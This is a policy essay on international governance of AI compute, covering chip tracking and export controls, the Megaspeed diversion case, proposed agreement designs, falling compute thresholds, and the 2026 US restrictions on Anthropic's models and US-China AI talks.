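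The Chip Security Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require some way of detecting whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements or location signals. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring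 tool, but gave no start date.

The United States could require location checks in every new Nvidia chip with a single law. Taiwan or South Korea could achieve much the same by refusing to make chips without them. Buyers may resist either way. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or shut-off functions, and Nvidia denied that they did. A system that reported only to the United States would let it monitor other countries' data centres. Buyers might more readily accept a system that shared the data among several governments, particularly if they trusted one of them.

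Knowing a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, because a developer in one country can rent chips in another. The United States has an advantage because American companies dominate the cloud market and its government can order them to identify their customers. Martin reports that the Commerce Department has also introduced rules on remote access that particularly affect Malaysia and Singapore. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have no comparable cloud companies, so they would have to make customer checks a condition of supplying more chips and rely on other governments to carry out the checks. Even a careful cloud company can miss a violation if a developer splits a large run among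 several providers.

Inspectors need permission from the country where the data centre is, whoever made the chips. They would not always have to see what a customer was computing. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the bill allows "periodic" audits, which could give a smuggler time to move chips in or out. Nuclear inspectors use unannounced and short-notice visits to prevent this kind of evasion.

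The last step is to penalize violators. The United States can put a company on its Entity List, the export blacklist, and co-producing states can cut off supplies from the stages they control. Both penalties mainly affect future purchases, because an installed chip can keep working for years.

A chip that needed a fresh licence from time to time would be easier to shut off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes this among its proposed hardware controls, and Foster plans a bill that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips. In a hub structure, one government would issue the licences and could turn off data centres around the world, which few other governments would accept. Co-producing states could instead require any three of five governments to sign each licence. No single government could then turn off a data centre, or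 keep one running against the wishes of the other four.

### The detection arithmetic

Suppose a violation has to pass three independent checks that each catch 40% of violations. The chance of getting past all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so together they catch about 78%. But if there are three routes with one check each, the violator will choose the route with the weakest check, so improving the other two checks to 90% still leaves the chance of catching the violation at 40%.

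When different countries control different stages of the supply chain, and every stage is necessary, several governments have a chance to notice a violation. Anyone building a secret factory for advanced chips, for example, would need lithography machines, other chipmaking tools and a supply of memory. Limits are easier to evade when several countries have suppliers of the same product, because a buyer can go to the supplier whose government checks buyers least carefully.

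| Structure | Detection if every state catches 40% | Detection if one state stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| One hub, one check | 40% | 0% |
| Three necessary stages | 78% | 64% |
| Three rival suppliers | 40% | 0% |

Co-production is therefore more robust when one government is careless or has been bought off. A hub state could also run three checks of its own, but the same agency would probably run them all, and a political decision to ignore violations would affect all three.

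Separate governments can still make the same mistake, as Japan and Norway did in the Toshiba case. If three states rely on the same false statement from a customer, their checks may be no more effective than a single check.

The 78% also applies only to secret production, not to the diversion of finished chips. Diversion happens after lithography, fabrication and memory, so nobody at those stages could have noticed anything wrong. The chip could then go to a data centre in any of dozens of countries, so detection depends on the weakest check among them.

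Larger violations are easier to catch. If a developer needs 50 illegal shipments to assemble its chips and each has an independent 5% chance of being caught, officials have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of catching at least one, compared with 5% if the developer needs only one shipment. Penalties also need to be harsher when detection is less likely. If a violation is worth 100 to a developer that keeps the benefit even when caught, the penalty has to exceed 128 to deter it when the chance of detection is 78%, and 250 when it is 40%.

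### The Megaspeed case

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was a large buyer of Nvidia chips, illustrates these steps. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 for possible export-control violations. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials jointly inspected the company.

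Malaysian trade records found by Bloomberg nevertheless show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At 40% of their full speed, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over two months. Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave American officials of the chips Megaspeed had bought through other hardware companies was 50,000 too low.

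Imports into Malaysia don't prove that any chips went to China, and Megaspeed says its business was lawful. Singapore's police found no offence, although investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In the rule, the department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

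The United States could blacklist Megaspeed on its own, but much of the evidence was in Malaysian customs records and in data centres elsewhere in South-East Asia. The United States also needed Singapore's help to question people there. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained of getting little US help with Singapore's own investigation. A country that hosts data centres has less reason to investigate carefully if it has to supply information and gets little in return.

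Shared control over chipmaking would not have solved this problem. A coalition of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could have threatened to cut off Megaspeed's future supply, but it would have needed the same Malaysian records and the same access to buildings. Malaysia and Singapore can affect whether a compute rule works, even though they can't stop anyone from making AI chips. Anyone who wants their help would probably have to offer something in return, such as a reliable supply of chips for data centres that cooperate with inspectors.

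Disagreement in Washington also slowed enforcement. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia's reported cut-off. Four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the delay by saying "commerce has the pen", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*. The delay occurred even though the voting rule seems to favour quick action. A committee from several departments can add a company to the blacklist by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that administers export controls.

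Trade policy contributed to a wider slowdown in US blacklisting. *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Megaspeed was the first addition since October 2025, and that the United States had held back from listing more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks, to avoid tension with China. A state with a hub can enforce limits without other states' agreement, but it can also choose not to enforce them when doing so is inconvenient.

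### Three designs for an agreement

Several researchers have designed agreements that combine these steps. Their proposals make quite different assumptions about the supply chain.

| | US- and China-led agreement | Secure Chips Agreement | Pause button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Main rule | Ban on training above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring above 10²² | Only states with certified AI regulation may import advanced chips | No training above a ceiling that experts revise |
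| Main means of enforcement | Monitored data centres, export controls and sanctions | Loss of chip imports | Limits built into chips, backed by licences, seizures and fines |
| What it needs from the supply chain | A small number of factories that monitors can track | Exporters that can deny chips to a violator | Chipmakers everywhere that build in the limits |

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement to stop developers from building AI much more capable than humans until they know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead it because most frontier development takes place there, and each could verify the other's compliance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for this.

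Their agreement would allow groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, only at monitored sites. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden group that small could not realistically break the ban on runs above that size. But it could pass the 10²² threshold for monitoring in 18 days. The monitoring rule would therefore rely partly on developers' honesty, unlike the ban.

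The plan relies on the concentrated supply chain to track new chips, but much of that chain is in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The governing council would start with only the United States and China and might later admit states with special leverage over AI. Including at least the chipmaking states from the start would be safer. Taiwan's membership would be diplomatically awkward because China claims the island, but the agreement could hardly work without an accurate count of TSMC's chips.

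This design has an advantage if China builds a complete chip industry. China would then have an alternative to foreign suppliers, but the agreement would still cover its factories as long as China took part. The number of factories to monitor matters more than which of the two leading countries they are in.

Belfield's agreement depends much more on keeping chips scarce. An international agency would certify that a state properly regulates its AI developers, and states without certification could not import advanced chips. Belfield notes that each civilian-military product covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chain have only one to three companies. By that measure, chips would be easier to withhold than nuclear technology. The agreement would also give states a way to regain access.

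The threat works best against countries that import their chips. It would give the United States little reason to accept inspections, and it has become weaker against China as Huawei has replaced Nvidia there. Much of that change came after Belfield's 2024 proposal. If the exporting states disagreed about whether a buyer deserved its certificate, the buyer would look for the most lenient exporter. An agreement would need exporters to accept the agency's decisions even when they lost sales as a result.

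Al Ramiah and colleagues combine hardware limits, tracking and legal rules, and think the system would probably collapse if any one of them were missing. They compare it to taxation, in which employers withhold some tax in advance and auditors later look for evasion. A chip that cannot be used in an illegally large training run works like withholding, because it prevents the violation. They admit that some of the necessary hardware is not ready.

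Their proposal has the strictest requirements for the supply chain because designers and factories must build the limits into new chips, and a single producer that refused could sell unrestricted chips to everyone else. In a hub structure, the hub state could order its companies to comply and block those that didn't. In a co-production structure, suppliers could refuse to equip or supply a factory that made unrestricted chips. The limits would be hard to enforce once a rival had its own version of every necessary stage, since nobody could withhold anything important from it.

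### A threshold that keeps falling

The most serious objection to all these plans is that developers need less and less compute to reach the same capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some of these models advanced the state of the art. Belfield describes 10²⁶ as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny, but a safety rule that applied only above that threshold would have missed these models.

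*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times across several studies. If progress is steady, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶/gᵗ operations in t years, where g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁴ is enough |
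|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

The range is too wide for anyone to sensibly fix a threshold for a decade. The small hidden groups of chips in Scher and colleagues' plan also become more dangerous. With a sixfold yearly gain, work that takes 16 H100s five years would take them ten months after one year of gains and 50 days after two.

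Regulators can lower the threshold, but then they have to monitor more sites. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, while a run of 10²⁴ takes about 290. Many more companies, universities and government agencies have 290 chips. Developers might also learn to train one model across many small sites, and monitoring each site separately would then miss the run.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict both AI training and research that would make it more efficient. Controlling the chip supply gives states little special advantage in restricting this research. The Netherlands can withhold a lithography machine from a foreign company, but it can't withhold an idea the company's researchers have already had. Inspectors could interview researchers, but this would be intrusive and would miss discoveries that AI systems made without human researchers.

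Changing the threshold is easier for a hub state, which can issue a new rule on its own. Several co-producing states would have to agree on each change, which creates opportunities for a veto. They could avoid this by letting a technical body change the number within agreed limits. Similarly, the European Commission can already update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI law without going through the full legislative process, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out. Governments might be more willing to delegate this decision at the start, before they know which of their companies a lower threshold would affect.

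The best reply to the objection is that developers use chips for more than training one model. They also run many experiments to find the efficiency gains, and Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Large-scale use takes even more chips. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people, or runs thousands of copies of a model to do research, needs a lot of computing power even if training the model took little.

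States could therefore regulate the total computing power a developer controls, as well as the size of each training run. A developer with tens of thousands of advanced chips might have to accept safety inspections even if it said each of its runs was small. The supply chain suits this kind of rule because officials can count chips at the factory without knowing how anyone will use them. A developer could still divide its chips among several companies, so officials would need good information about who owned and rented them.

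This reply is weaker when someone needs only one copy of a dangerous model. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, while a few can run it. The files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If such a model helped people make biological weapons, limits on large data centres would do little to stop a small group that already had a copy. Compute rules have to prevent that model from being trained or released, because they offer much weaker protection afterwards.

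Barnett concludes that governments may not recognise when control becomes impossible, and that they should start tracking chips before they know whether they will need to. Finding chips already sold is much harder than counting new ones, so every year without a registry leaves more hardware to locate later. Barnett also wants chip production to stay concentrated, which conflicts with efforts by China and many other countries to build their own chip industries.

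## Setting international safety standards under each structure

States need a safety standard before they can enforce it by limiting compute, and they can reach a common one in two ways. A state that controls a hub can write the standard itself and deny chips, cloud services or AI models to anyone who does not comply. States that need each other's inputs can negotiate a common rule, or keep their own rules and recognise one another's as equivalent.

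The same governments can end up with very different rules depending on whether they negotiate or a hub state decides. Suppose four states would ideally set the strictness of a testing rule at 3, 6, 8 and 9 out of 10, and having no rule counts as 0. If each state dislikes a rule more the further it is from its ideal, the most reluctant state will accept anything below 6, because a 6 would be as bad for it as no rule. The other three could therefore negotiate a rule just under 6, but if only the reluctant state could propose a rule, they would have to settle for 3. A hub state gets its own ideal as long as the others would rather comply than lose access, so the rule is 9 if the hub is the strictest state and 3 if it is the most relaxed. If the rule is 3, the other states can be stricter at home but cannot make the hub's developers follow their rules.

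### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and since 2001 the FATF's standards have also covered the financing of terrorism. Its roughly 40 members set these standards by consensus, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. The FATF is not based on a treaty and cannot impose fines. It sends assessors to check whether countries comply, then publishes a grey list of countries with serious gaps and a black list of the worst cases.

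Banks enforce the FATF's listings because regulators punish banks that handle dirty money. HSBC, for example, paid the United States $1.9 billion in 2012. When the FATF lists a country, banks in New York and London ask that country's banks for more documents, hold up their payments, charge them more or close their accounts. Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in an IMF working paper that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

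Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) tests whether this pressure changes laws by comparing how soon countries made financing terrorism a crime in the way the FATF requires. Listed countries did so sooner than others, and the effect was stronger in countries more exposed to international finance, as one would expect if banks were applying the pressure. For example, the FATF named Thailand in February 2012 as a country making too little progress. Thailand passed a law on terrorist financing a year later and came off the lists in 2013.

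Critics say much of this compliance is only formal. In a 2022 review, the FATF found that 76% of the countries it had assessed had the laws it wanted, up from 36% in 2012, but only 9% were effective at stopping criminals from hiding behind companies. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to stay anonymous and sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in rich countries were laxer than those in tax havens, which had faced far more pressure from the lists.

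An AI version could list countries that let developers release dangerous models untested, and leave chip sellers and cloud companies to treat customers there as risky. But a bank may earn a few thousand dollars from a doubtful account and lose a billion over it, while a chip seller can earn hundreds of millions from a doubtful customer. Sellers would turn customers away only if they feared very large fines. The gap between law and practice would probably reappear, since a country could require tests but let its developers choose easy ones.

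The FATF is also less of a hub than it looks. A few dozen governments negotiate the rules, and other countries follow them because they need access to American and European banks.

### The American rules of June 2026

The United States came closer to setting a standard alone on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency must decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, which the government would help select. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

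Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and the more powerful Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Officials had apparently learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against helping hackers. Anthropic said the technique had found only minor flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. It complied with the order by withdrawing both models for everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says this was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

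The controls lasted 18 days. The government let some vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with extra safeguards, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

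A hub can change a developer's behaviour quickly, but it is less clear what standard the United States was applying. If the safeguards were too weak, Americans could have abused Fable as easily as foreigners, yet the order covered only foreigners. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, suggests that officials may have wanted to stop everyone and used the law they had. This is plausible. According to an article in Just Security, courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory licensing system without some basis in statute. The government had also already used export law against Huawei when internet law offered no way to exclude the company.

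On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government approved a wider release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is now voluntary only in name. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an October Lawfare article by the same author, says it is still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could directly affect safety, because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

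The framework also leaves out openly available models and does not apply to Chinese developers, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). American control over American models therefore cannot by itself set a worldwide standard. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that other companies, some of them Chinese, already had similar hacking capabilities or soon would.

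### What foreign users lost

The EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, shortly before the cut-off. More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts asked the United States to lift the restrictions, the German Marshall Fund reports. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the loss of access.

The immediate economic damage was probably small. Shamir points out that OpenAI's models remained available and could do most of the same work, and that Europe had not yet built American models deeply into its public services. The political damage was greater. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the episode a step towards normalising such cut-offs. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member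 of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that British defence companies and other partners announced plans for a national frontier model.

Few of these plans will soon produce a model that rivals the best American ones. But users who don't need the best model can already download a Chinese one, which no American safety test covers. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that if the United States acts alone, it could gain leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence on it later. If so, the United States could lose the power to apply its safety standard abroad at about the time it settles on one.

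### Negotiated and equivalent rules

States with different legal systems may find it easier to recognise each other's rules than to write a common one. Liu calls the aim "functional equivalence", meaning that the rules differ but produce equally good security and accountability. The best-developed example is in aviation, where American and European regulators accept many of each other's findings under an agreement that took effect in 2011, so Boeing and Airbus need not repeat every test.

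The arrangement also gave Europe a way to correct the United States. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019 and the EU did so a day later. The American regulator, which had left much of the original safety review to Boeing, followed on 13 March. It cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, but the European regulator completed its own examination before allowing flights two months later. Boeing could not ignore the European regulator because it needed European customers. Europe could also judge the aircraft for itself because it had engineers and a large aircraft manufacturer.

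| | FATF | US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US–EU aviation agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | About 40 members, by consensus | US government | Each side, for its own approvals |
| Speed | First standards in under a year | 90 minutes' notice | Three years from signature to taking effect |
| Published criteria | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duration | Since 1990, with revisions | 18 days | Since 2011 |

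In AI, Europe has a regulator and a large market but no developer close to the leading American ones. RUSI contrasts the secret American threshold with the EU's AI law, which publicly sets out when the EU's AI Office may demand information, test a model or bring in independent experts. The secrecy makes the American rule less legitimate abroad, and Europe cannot recognise the American test as equivalent if it is not allowed to see the pass mark. Hacking ability may still be a good place to begin mutual recognition. The United States and the EU have committed to seeking a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity, and the German Marshall Fund proposes building a transatlantic working group on frontier AI around it.

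Negotiated rules take a long time to come into force. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its requirements for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Legislators had to add those requirements during the negotiations because ChatGPT was released after the proposal. If governments instead recognize each other's safety approvals, the risk is different, because a developer can seek approval from whichever government has the least demanding requirements.

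It can also end abruptly. The EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The United States responded to the second ruling by creating a body to hear European complaints about surveillance. The EU thus persuaded a stronger state to change how it supervised its intelligence agencies, but only after years in which companies did not know which rules would survive.

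### Holding the hub to its own standard

In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from reporting their owners. The FATF has put some members, including Turkey and South Africa, on its grey list, but never the United States. Listing the United States would achieve little, because the lists work through banks that depend on American business.

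Supply networks give other states no automatic way to correct a hub either, so the first checks are domestic. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set by law. It said the June action did not meet that standard, but it chose to negotiate instead of suing. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review whenever a president restricts a model. These checks would help foreign users indirectly, but American lawmakers and judges have no duty to represent them. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) makes a similar point about an earlier dispute. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company could ask an American court for an injunction, but a foreign military customer in its position could not.

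A distributed supply chain gives foreign suppliers more to bargain with. Shamir's examples are the semiconductor industries of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, Britain's AI testing capacity, and the revenue and data that American developers get from foreign users. The German Marshall Fund argues that export controls on frontier AI cannot work without the countries that supply key parts of the chip industry.

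Threats to withhold these inputs vary greatly in credibility. Suppose the Netherlands would lose 40 by stopping lithography exports to American factories and gain 10 if the United States followed a common safety standard. Washington would not believe a Dutch threat to stop the exports. If Europe stood to gain the same 10 but would lose only 2 by barring one untested American model from its market, carrying out that threat would be worthwhile even with a one-in-four chance of success.

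The EU's AI law already contains threats of the second kind, including fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. Shamir thinks Europe could manage without Fable for a while, which suggests that it could exclude one developer as long as others complied. Europe would lose much more if all the leading American developers refused together. The United States could also retaliate by restricting supplies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory.

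Suppliers might achieve more by asking for fair procedures than by trying to control the content of the American standard. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* suggests the International Energy Agency as a model. After the 1973 oil crisis, its members agreed to hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies fail. An AI agreement could require the United States to give notice, share its evidence and keep models available to allied cyber defenders while officials settled a dispute. In return, the suppliers could promise reliable deliveries and apply the same tests at home.

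Such a promise would need to bind the US government. Gupta proposes contracts that forbid AI companies from withdrawing service during a conflict, but a company cannot use a contract to defy an export order. Hosting American models in European data centres would not help much. As a reader commenting on Shamir's essay pointed out, the June order applied to Anthropic as a company, wherever its servers were.

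At a G7 summit in France in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for a US-led coalition with binding safety rules for frontier AI, the German Marshall Fund reports. According to RUSI, the leaders at the summit did not discuss the order against Anthropic, although it was only days old.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China is the only supplier that has recently won concessions from the United States by withholding something important. It used rare earths to bargain over tariffs and export controls, not AI safety. The two governments have since held separate talks about AI.

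During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments published nearly identical texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", but that is only Trump's preferred name for the technology. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, said the next round of the dialogue would take place in November.

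Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

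| Subject | Meeting | Public record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | September | Matching texts from both governments | *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Matching texts from both governments | *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* |
| "Minimum guardrails" | November | News reports, with no published details | BigGo Finance |
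| Humans in military AI decisions | November | Bessent's account | AsiaOne |

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. The 2026 understanding covers far more military decisions, but it will be harder to hold either government to it because the record is one official's interview rather than a written statement. The understanding could also permit autonomy in smaller military actions, since *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

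Both summits involved supply leverage, but it had no visible connection to the AI agreements. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that the September package included Chinese purchases of American coal and better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. In November the two sides agreed to maintain their trade truce, which includes China's suspension of its newer mineral controls. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before that meeting. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the leaders did not settle their disputes over chips and export controls. Neither government is known to have offered chips or minerals in exchange for a safety commitment.

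In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This is the reverse of what one might expect from a hub that enforces safety. Xi gave up little by making the appeal, and China has an interest in rules that would slow the country in the lead. Nobody has tested whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Still, the United States, which has the most control over the supply chain, publicly wants the weaker international rule, like the hub in the earlier example that wanted a 3.

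### One lever for rivalry and safety

The United States restricts chip sales to keep China behind in AI. If it used the same restrictions to demand safety inspections, China might assume the real purpose was still to hold it back.

Safety demands are more believable when they also burden the state that makes them. Suppose China initially thinks it equally likely that Washington wants safer AI or a weaker China. If a government with either aim would be equally likely to demand inspections of Chinese data centres, the demand alone should not change China's view. But suppose Washington also offers to open American data centres to inspection. If a government concerned with safety would make this offer 80% of the time and one concerned only with rivalry would make it 20% of the time, the offer should raise China's estimate of the probability that Washington wants safer AI from 50% to 80%.

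China would also have to believe it would get the chips. If it valued them at 30 and put the burden of inspections at 10, it would accept only if it thought the chance of receiving them was more than one in three. American officials who want to keep China behind would have reason to maintain the controls even if every Chinese developer passed every test.

FATF members have kept their lists somewhat apart from such rivalries. They suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put it on the black list, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. This let other countries keep treating the lists mainly as a judgement about financial crime. A hub state setting standards alone has no other members to stop it from letting its rivalries influence them.

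The opposing argument is that rivals rarely negotiate about security unless they are under pressure. In 1979 NATO decided to place new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe and offered to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived in 1983 but returned in 1985. Two years later the two sides agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of that type and to let inspectors watch. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power probably mattered too, but the missiles gave the United States something to trade.

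Chip controls could be useful in the same way. The rare-earth dispute and the truce that followed gave Trump and Xi more reason to meet, and AI was on the agenda when they did. But an incident channel helps both countries whatever happens to chip exports, so they would probably have agreed to it without pressure. A commitment to inspections would be a much harder test of the argument. The United States has not told China which safety measures would earn access to advanced chips, whereas by 1981 it had told the Soviet Union exactly which missiles to dismantle to stop the deployment.
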